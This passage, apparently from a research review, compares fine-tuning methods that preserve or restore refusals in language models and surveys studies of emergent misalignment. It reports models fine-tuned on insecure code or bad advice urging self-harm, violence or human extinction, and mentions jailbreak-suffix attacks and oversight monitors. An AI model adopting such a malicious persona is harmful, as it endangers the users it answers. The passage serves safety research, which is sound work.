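At rank 32, SaLoRA trains 16.8 million parameters, the same number as LoRA, so its advantage can't come from training fewer. Its starting values alone are unlikely to explain the advantage, because PiSSA also starts from the strongest parts of W and did worse than LoRA on all four models at both ranks. Doubling LoRA's rank increased harmful answers on one model and reduced them on the other three, so in this experiment the direction of the updates mattered more than their rank.

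The protected directions and the requests used for the table's safety test both came from AdvBench, so the results show little about other kinds of harmful requests. Li and colleagues also attacked Llama-3.1-8B by adding a jailbreak suffix to requests, again from AdvBench, and the model fine-tuned with SaLoRA stayed about as safe as the original.

In a separate experiment, Llama-2-7B trained on 15,000 common-sense examples at rank 64 reached 65.7% accuracy with SaLoRA and gave harmful answers to 0.7% of requests. With LoRA, it reached 62.8% and gave harmful answers to 8.5%. Almost all of the accuracy gain came from HellaSwag, one of eight tests. LoRA scored 30.1% there, not far above guessing, so part of that gain may reflect a problem with LoRA's training or answer format.

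### LSSF

A developer may only discover after training that a model has lost its refusals. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, add safety back at that point. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the original safe model on 500 harmful requests with harmful answers. Subtracting the resulting weights from the safe ones gives a safety vector δ, which contains a difference for every matrix.
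2. Run the safe model on 128 other harmful requests with refusals. For each matrix, standardise the outputs and find their strongest directions. These form the columns of U, and P = UUᵀ projects onto them.
3. Add αPδ to the model that has lost its refusals, where α controls the strength of the correction. (The full method also gives stronger directions more weight.)

The number of directions varies between matrices. If σ_i is the i-th singular value of the outputs, let p_i be its square divided by the sum of all the squares. LSSF keeps the smallest number r of directions for which

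$$\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{r}p_i\log p_i}{-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i} > \eta$$

Suppose four directions have shares p of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The two strongest account for 57% of the entropy and the three strongest for 79%. With η = 0.5, the method keeps two directions, and with η = 0.9 it keeps all four.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to sort 50,000 questions from Yahoo Answers into ten categories, apparently with 500 harmful examples mixed in. They compared LSSF with RESTA, which adds back the whole safety vector, and Lisa, which alternates between training on safety data and task data while limiting how far the weights move.

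| Method | Accuracy on the task | AdvBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without protection | 63% | 4% |
| RESTA | 25% | 33% |
| Lisa | 45% | 89% |
| LSSF | 64% | 100% |

LSSF restored refusals without reducing accuracy, whereas adding the whole vector badly damaged the model. After full fine-tuning on medical questions, LSSF also raised the refusal rate from 11% to 99%, while a measure of overlap with the reference answers fell only from 0.44 to 0.42.

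In another experiment, full fine-tuning on jailbreaks made Llama-3.1-8B safer but lowered its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 68.3% to 20.0%. Adding only the selected part of that change to the original model gave the same refusal rates and a BBH score of 68.5%. A low-rank filter can therefore remove damage after training, even if training changed every parameter.

LSSF needs few harmful prompts to find the safety-related directions. Accuracy on Yahoo Answers was 54% with 16 prompts and 64% with either 64 or 128 prompts. The refusal tests used three sets of requests that were not involved in building the correction, so they are stronger evidence of generalisation than SaLoRA's tests on AdvBench.

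The part that LSSF selects may not be very small, though. With α = 1, the refusal rate approached 100% only when η was above 0.8. At η = 0.9, LSSF kept over 30% of the directions in at least one attention matrix, since the shares it kept in two matrices of the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points. SaLoRA protects only 32 directions.

### Freezing weights that matter for safety

A simpler idea is to find the individual weights that matter for safety and freeze them, which makes the update sparse. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) tested this by freezing the highest-ranked safety weights, which it calls neurons, during training on Alpaca. This preserved refusals only when there were 10 training examples and the frozen share exceeded 50%. Freezing probably fails otherwise because, if only a few weights produce refusals,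 training can change the surrounding weights enough to create routes that bypass them.

Freezing whole layers seems to work better. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) identifies a block of middle layers that matter for safety, such as layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3-8B, counting from zero. Freezing that block while fine-tuning the rest of the model helped preserve refusals, and freezing only part of it helped less. Freezing the layers before or after the block did not help and sometimes made safety worse.

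This comparison separates the effect of an update's location from the effect of its size. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers. Freezing layers 6 to 12 protected refusals even though it left 25 layers trainable, while freezing layers 13 to 31 left only 13 trainable and did not protect them.

The drawback of freezing layers is that the model can't use them to learn its new task. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) therefore describes freezing as maintaining basic safety but limiting adaptation. An overview in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) also concludes that freezing individual safety weights generally doesn't prevent later fine-tuning attacks.

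### Comparing safety at a useful level of accuracy

A method can look safe because it kept the model from learning much. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore also tested Safe LoRA on the same tasks as LoRA, and chose one copy of the model for accuracy and another for safety. The table compares these with the most accurate LoRA copies. Each pair of numbers gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

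| Task and model | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 1B | 9.7 / 9.4% | 35.8 / 11.2% | 32.7 / 7.2% | 31.1 / 5.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 45.9 / 5.1% | 68.5 / 6.9% | 67.8 / 3.2% | 49.7 / 2.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 8B | 44.4 / 6.8% | 76.8 / 7.0% | 81.6 / 5.9% | 71.0 / 5.1% |
| Science, Llama 1B | 26.1 / 9.4% | 55.4 / 10.8% | 47.4 / 8.3% | 46.3 / 6.0% |
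| Science, Llama 8B | 48.1 / 5.1% | 74.1 / 3.6% | 69.9 / 6.7% | 67.7 / 3.3% |
| Science, Qwen3 8B | 23.7 / 6.8% | 77.7 / 5.7% | 75.9 / 9.7% | 67.8 / 6.6% |

The safest copy of Llama 8B on GSM8K was less than four points more accurate than the original model. It would rank first in a test of safety alone, although it had learned little of the task. The most accurate copy was almost as safe and nearly 18 points more accurate.

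When the researchers chose copies by accuracy, Safe LoRA made two of the three models in the table both less accurate and less safe on the science questions. Across all four tasks and four models, the most accurate Safe LoRA copy gave more harmful answers than LoRA in five of 16 comparisons, one of them by only 0.03 points. The researchers conclude that Safe LoRA improves safety on both Llama models at some cost to accuracy. Their results for the most accurate copies of Llama 8B don't fully support this, because harmful answers also rose on the true-or-false task, from 7.8% to 10.0%.

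These results weaken the claim by Hsu and colleagues that Safe LoRA protects refusals with little loss of usefulness. The loss was about one point on summaries, but Llama 1B lost eight points on the science questions. The effect also depends on the model, since Safe LoRA raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by almost five points.

SaLoRA's results on Alpaca need similar caution, although Vishnubhotla and colleagues didn't test SaLoRA. The results don't measure how well the models learned from Alpaca. They also come from a single pass through the data, which may exaggerate LoRA's lasting damage to safety, since safety can recover in later passes. The SaLoRA and Safe LoRA studies used different ranks, learning rates, harmful requests and judges, so their published scores aren't directly comparable.

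Llama Guard may also have misjudged replies in the tests of LSSF. Zhou and colleagues used it to measure refusals in models they had trained to answer with a category, and it may have misjudged those answers as it did the one-letter answers after training on ARC. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers, which is higher when another language model gives the text a lower probability. High perplexity can reveal incoherent replies that need separate checking. They also suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the new task, for instance as multiple-choice questions, to test the model in the way people will use it.

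### What the methods assume

All of these methods need access to a model's weights, so someone who fine-tunes a commercial model through an online service can't apply them independently. Safe LoRA also needs an unaligned version of the model. If no base model is available, a developer can create an unaligned version by training the aligned model on a few harmful examples. Hsu and colleagues found that this worked about as well as using the base model. It may give a direction more specific to safety, because the difference between a base model and a chat model also includes learning to hold a conversation and follow instructions.

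SaLoRA and LSSF depend on having representative harmful prompts. A pharmacy might build its protection from requests about weapons and fraud, but its main risk is questions about dangerous doses. If the two kinds of prompts produce different internal vectors, the method may protect the wrong directions. The strongest directions on harmful prompts may also have little to do with harm, since ordinary English sentences probably produce many of the same ones. SaLoRA doesn't compare harmful prompts with harmless ones to remove the directions they share.

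The least certain assumption is that safety depends on a few separate directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) finds that directions with a large effect on harmful behaviour also have a large effect on useful behaviour. It also describes earlier evidence that several directions control refusals, and that models refuse prompts less often when the prompts avoid activating those directions. If these findings hold, protecting a few directions may miss some safety behaviour, but protecting many may prevent useful learning.

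Protecting a matrix's output directions doesn't fully protect the model's behaviour either. An update to an early layer changes the inputs to every later layer, so later outputs can move along protected directions even though SaLoRA keeps each trained change away from those directions. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that limiting only the weights or only the internal vectors is not enough, and restricts both.

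None of these comparisons reports needless refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest but not its 250 harmless ones.

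## Insecure code and the misbehaviour that low-rank training spread

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to harmless questions on unrelated subjects. A test of refusals may not detect this. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack. The answers didn't mention the flaws or show any harmful intent. When asked about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money or argued for wiping out humanity.

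*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that occurs outside the subject of the training data and that a loss of ability doesn't explain. A model trained on bad medical advice doesn't meet this definition merely by giving more such advice. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues tested misaligned models of this kind on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and saw no strong effect. Developers therefore need to test with harmless questions as well as harmful ones to find the problem.

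Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found that training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code spread more misbehaviour with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, even though LoRA makes a smaller update. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% of the time with full fine-tuning.

### The same code with LoRA and full fine-tuning

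Drake and Eberstadt used Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples and a control set in which the same requests had secure answers. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of the model for one pass, using either rank-32 LoRA on every matrix or full fine-tuning. They then asked each model eight open questions unrelated to code and sampled 800 answers, or 2,000 in some tests of the base model.

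Another language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 3.41% | 0.34% |
| Base | 1.84% | 0.06% |

These rates combine four random seeds with 800 answers each. The instruction-tuned models gave about 109 misaligned answers out of 3,200 with LoRA and about 11 out of 3,200 with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the rate of misaligned answers was 3.31 percentage points higher after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 6.28. The interval is wide partly because there were only eight questions. With full fine-tuning, the results for insecure and secure code did not clearly differ.

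The effect also varied between runs. One LoRA run produced a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, so Drake and Eberstadt had to leave that run out of a later experiment.

The judge agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of 678 answers, and with the researchers on all 100 answers they checked. This is good agreement, but the 2.2% disagreement is not much smaller than the difference between the two methods. If only a few percent of the 100 answers were misaligned, the researchers checked very few misaligned answers. Still, the same judge scored both methods, so its mistakes could produce the difference only if they favoured one method.

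### Results by rank

Drake and Eberstadt then varied LoRA's rank, with one seed and 800 answers at each rank.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

Misalignment fell with each increase in rank. Sampling noise can't explain the whole decline, since the standard error at rank 1 is only about 1.1 points. But each rank was run only once, so the results don't show how much depends on the seed. Other experiments in the same study gave 3.41% and 4.75% for rank 32, compared with 5.1% here. The amount of insecure code rose overall but fell at rank 32, so there is weaker evidence that higher ranks learned the intended task better.

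Models trained with more capacity also answered more often in code, even when questions were unrelated to programming. This could hide misalignment, because code rarely expresses an opinion about humanity. But the share of coherent prose answers that were misaligned also fell, so the switch to code explains only part of the trend.

To check full fine-tuning in the same way, Drake and Eberstadt prompted the programming version of the model to reason step by step, which raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%. At most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned, but that figure is two answers out of 114, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

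The decline with rank did not appear in the smaller 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. A developer who tested a 14B model at rank 1 would have had no warning of what happened at 32B.

### Movement along a misalignment direction

The researchers also looked inside the models. They averaged the internal vectors that accompany misaligned answers and subtracted the average for aligned answers, which gives a direction P. They call it a persona direction, because earlier work had linked such directions to a model taking on a generally malicious character. They then ran a fixed set of prompts through each model before and after fine-tuning. If Δ is the average change in the internal vectors, its alignment with P is

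$$\cos(\Delta, P) = \frac{\Delta \cdot P}{\lVert \Delta \rVert\, \lVert P \rVert}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the model moved exactly in the misalignment direction, and −1 that it moved exactly the opposite way. Random directions give about zero. The instruction-tuned model scored +0.17 after rank-1 LoRA, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning.

The cosine does not depend on how far each model moved. Rank-1 LoRA moved the vectors by 88 units in total and full fine-tuning by 154, so rank-1 LoRA moved them about 15 units in the misalignment direction and full fine-tuning about 16 units in the opposite direction. Even at rank 1, only about 3% of the squared movement lay along the misalignment direction (0.17² ≈ 0.03).

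Full fine-tuning gave similar negative values on insecure and secure code, averaging −0.073 and −0.065 over four seeds, so little of the effect can be attributed to the code being insecure. With LoRA the training data did matter, because secure code gave a value close to zero. The researchers derived the direction from LoRA models, including some of those they then measured, which may have raised LoRA's values somewhat.

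The direction does affect behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt extracted it from one model and added it to the internal vectors of a second model that shared only its pretraining. On average, 2.83% of the second model's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction of the same length.

### A cheap way to lower the loss

Their explanation is that a model can learn to write insecure code in two ways. It can build a separate skill that affects only coding requests, or it can strengthen an existing malicious persona, which also makes insecure code more likely. Strengthening the persona takes a simpler change to the weights but affects every subject. According to this account, low-rank LoRA lacks the capacity for the separate skill and strengthens the persona instead, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill without relying on the persona.

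To test this, they shifted the model's internal vectors slightly along the persona direction and measured the change in training loss. Before training, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code, so moving towards the persona lowered the loss. After full fine-tuning, the slope was about −0.004, so moving towards the persona barely changed the loss. Full fine-tuning also showed no misaligned phase. At each of eight points during training, at most 0.75% of the model's answers were misaligned, although it had started to write insecure code early on.

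But the slope on secure code was −0.37, about 70% as steep as the slope on insecure code. Moving towards the persona therefore made secure code more likely too, and only the difference of 0.15 is specific to insecure code. The direction may partly represent something harmless, such as a plainer style of answering.

Capacity in this account also has to mean something other than the amount of information an update can store. A rank-1 update to every matrix of Qwen2.5-32B has roughly 8.4 million parameters, which could store about 17 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. If the 6,000 answers average 300 tokens, they contain about 1.8 million bits at 1 bit per token. Even if a single pass stores far less per parameter, the update probably has room for the whole dataset. The limit at rank 1 may instead be the number of directions available in each matrix, or the time available to learn a separate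 skill. Drake and Eberstadt don't separate these possibilities.

Feng and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, where an unintended preference was also strongest at rank 1, give the idea some independent support.

Other models fit less well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o. On Google's Gemma-2-27B, Drake and Eberstadt found that training on insecure code roughly doubled the amount of insecure code the model wrote, from 10% to 21%, but raised broad misalignment only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which could be chance. They suggest that writing insecure code is closer to general misbehaviour in some models than in others. They can't measure this distance in GPT-4o, and their direct measure of it in Qwen was weak. Without a better measure, their explanation can fit almost any new result.

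### Openly harmful advice

Full fine-tuning gave no protection against misalignment when the training answers were openly harmful. After Drake and Eberstadt trained models on 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice, the instruction-tuned 32B model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 22% of the time, and the 7B model about 24% of the time. When trained on good medical advice, the 32B model gave misaligned answers 1% of the time.

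They also tried two other sets of bad advice and had the training answers rated for open harmfulness. The rates in the table are averages for the base and instruction-tuned 32B models after full fine-tuning. The last column gives the size of the loss slope along the persona direction at the end of training.

| Training data | Harm rating | Misaligned answers | Loss slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
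| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

More openly harmful data did not always do more damage. Of the three kinds of advice, sports advice was rated the most openly harmful but led to the lowest rate of misalignment. The loss slope correctly ranks all four datasets by misalignment, but an unrelated measure would do so by chance one time in 24, and each result comes from a single seed.

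Drake and Eberstadt explain that fitting bad medical advice directly leads a model to misbehave generally, whatever its capacity. When they kept only the strongest directions of the full medical update, misalignment rose steadily with the number kept, so the behaviour depended on many directions in the weights, not one. They didn't train LoRA on the same medical data, so their study can't show whether a low rank changes how much misbehaviour spreads from openly harmful advice.

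### Interventions that helped or backfired

The most effective intervention changed the prompts. Drake and Eberstadt used inoculation prompting, adding a statement to every training example that the insecure code was intended for a legitimate security exercise. With rank-32 LoRA, this reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero in the instruction-tuned model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. The statement gave a benign reason for the insecure code, so the model no longer had to adopt a malicious persona to fit the training examples. It also wrote less insecure code after training, about 10% instead of 28%, and a larger share of its code was coherent.

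Removing the persona direction from the internal vectors throughout LoRA training also reduced misalignment. When the researchers then tested the model without this intervention, 2.0% of its coherent prose was misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they had removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time. The results for both interventions come from one run per condition.

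A similar approach increased misalignment on medical advice. During full fine-tuning of the 7B model, the researchers pushed its internal vectors away from the persona direction at every step. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, averaged over three seeds, while pushing along random directions left the rate at or below its original level. The model probably learned to cancel the push, and that learned change remained and strengthened the persona once the push stopped.

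They conclude that removing the direction works when the persona is only a shortcut to a hidden task, and can do harm when the data is openly bad. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. The code experiment used LoRA on a 32B model and set the persona component to zero. The medical experiment used full fine-tuning on a 7B model and subtracted a fixed amount, which training could counteract. Setting the component to zero during medical training would make the comparison fairer.

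In the 32B model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction from a band of late layers after training lowered the share of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference.

### Unequal learning rates

LoRA trained at a learning rate of 0.00001 and full fine-tuning at 0.00002. LoRA usually works best at about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, so its rate here was about a twentieth of the usual best rate, and it may have trained much more gently. The effective mismatch is probably smaller than twentyfold, because Drake and Eberstadt divided LoRA's update, BA, by √r instead of by the rank r. With α = 64 and r = 32, this multiplies BA by 11.3, whereas ordinary LoRA would multiply it by 2.

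They tried full fine-tuning at learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005 for one to three passes over the data, and at most 1.6% of coherent prose was misaligned. The range includes the rate used for LoRA, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to explain full fine-tuning's low result. They don't report a similar set of tests for LoRA.

They also tested whether full fine-tuning avoided misalignment because its update was too large, by penalising the distance from the original weights.

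| Strength of penalty | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

Smaller updates didn't produce LoRA's level of misalignment, which is evidence against update size as the cause. But this doesn't answer the question about learning rates, because the stronger penalties stopped the model from learning to write insecure code at all, so there was no learned behaviour to spread. The cosine doesn't answer it either. It ignores the length of the movement, but it can't show where LoRA would have moved at a higher learning rate.

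A better learning rate could change LoRA's result in either direction. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA on several harmful datasets and usually found more misalignment when the training loss was lower. If that pattern holds here, the low learning rate made LoRA look safer than it is, and the true gap is larger. But the rank-64 model seems to have learned more about insecure code than the rank-1 model and misbehaved less. If more training has the same effect as a higher rank, a higher learning rate might eliminate the gap.

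The comparison between ranks has a similar problem, because dividing by √r makes the first training steps larger at higher ranks. If α stayed at 64, the first step at rank 64 would be about eight times as large as at rank 1, and the decline in misalignment at higher ranks might come partly from faster training. A fair test would tune the learning rate at each rank and compare models that reproduce held-out insecure code equally well. Without such a test, the result shows that these LoRA settings spread more misbehaviour than full fine-tuning on this model, but not that low rank caused the difference.

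### A single rank-1 adapter and the length of answers

Rao and colleagues used a much smaller update. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky and a safe answer, and compared a single rank-1 LoRA adapter with rank-32 LoRA on all the usual matrices. If the single adapter changes one MLP matrix, it has 18,944 parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 6 bits per training example, far too few to memorise the advice. The adapter could still make the model misaligned on unrelated questions, so a general change in behaviour apparently takes little information to store.

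The comparison is weaker evidence about rank itself because other settings also differed. The small adapter had a scaling constant of 256 and a learning rate of 0.00002, the larger update had a scaling constant of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001, and the two changed different numbers of matrices.

Rao and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether misalignment can be reversed. They trained each model on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order with the larger update. At regular intervals, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight questions. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to remove most of the misalignment with either size of update. The models then stayed aligned even when training returned to risky advice, as if the safe examples had made them resistant.

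But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and renewed training on risky advice could misalign the model again. The researchers don't establish why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 of them provide more training than 40 short ones. They may also teach a cautious, detailed style that carries over to other questions. In either case, counting examples made the model seem easier to repair with safe advice than it was.

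Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that training on safe answers about almost any of their subjects brought misalignment close to zero, even when the harmful training had been about something else. They didn't measure how long the repair lasts under further harmful training, so their result is compatible with Rao and colleagues' finding that a repaired model can become misaligned again. Askin and colleagues paired their safe and harmful answers, but pairing doesn't guarantee that the answers were the same length.

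Sudden changes inside the adapter didn't reliably predict misbehaviour either. Rao and colleagues saw the direction of the rank-1 adapter's training turn abruptly around step 200, as in an earlier study, but the model's answers didn't change at the same time.

### What the data and the starting model contribute

Part of the difference between insecure code and medical advice may come from the kind of request in the training data. Askin and colleagues combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They trained a model on harmful answers for each combination and tested it on all the others. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task, though it spread strongly between advice and tutoring.

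Answering an open question is closer to giving advice than to completing code, so we would expect misbehaviour learned from medical advice to spread further on the eight questions than misbehaviour learned from code. But this doesn't explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning gave different results on the same code, or why misbehaviour learned from sports advice spread so much less than misbehaviour learned from medical advice.

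The starting model also matters. Before any harmful training, Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal vectors for each test question. These vectors predicted about 20 to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmful the answers later became. Some questions may allow more harmful answers than others, or the model may already associate them with harmful answers.

Earlier training may also affect how widely misbehaviour spreads. Askin and colleagues pretrained small models on an artificial language in which either of two answers could be correct, and labelled one of them misaligned. When they raised the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, the spread from later narrow training rose from 7% to 15% on the hardest task but hardly changed on the easiest. The artificial answers have no harmful meaning, so the experiment shows only how such a pattern might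 spread.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters moved along seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They compared rank-16 LoRA with full fine-tuning on three datasets, none of which was insecure code. When the data was dangerous, both methods moved the models in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91. The reversal that Drake and Eberstadt saw is therefore not a general difference between the methods.

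Their results also show why one direction is not enough to judge a model. Two Llama models had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtly false professional advice did so 29.2% of the time. A monitor that used all seven directions missed only 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints in held-out LoRA runs and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones, though it may need recalibrating for full fine-tuning.

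Small question sets add further uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues compared LoRA runs with different learning-rate schedules, looking for one that was safer than another despite a lower training loss. With 24 questions, the largest safety advantage they found in such a run was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 320 questions it shrank to about 2 points, so most of it was probably noise. Drake and Eberstadt used only eight questions, so noise could affect their results even more, although their four seeds help.

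A single rate of misbehaviour also doesn't show what kind of harm a model does. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 prompts about eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, to test eight models trained on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate sometimes misbehaved in very different ways. All of these runs used one LoRA recipe at rank 32, so it remains unknown whether the rank of an update changes the kind of misbehaviour as well as the amount.
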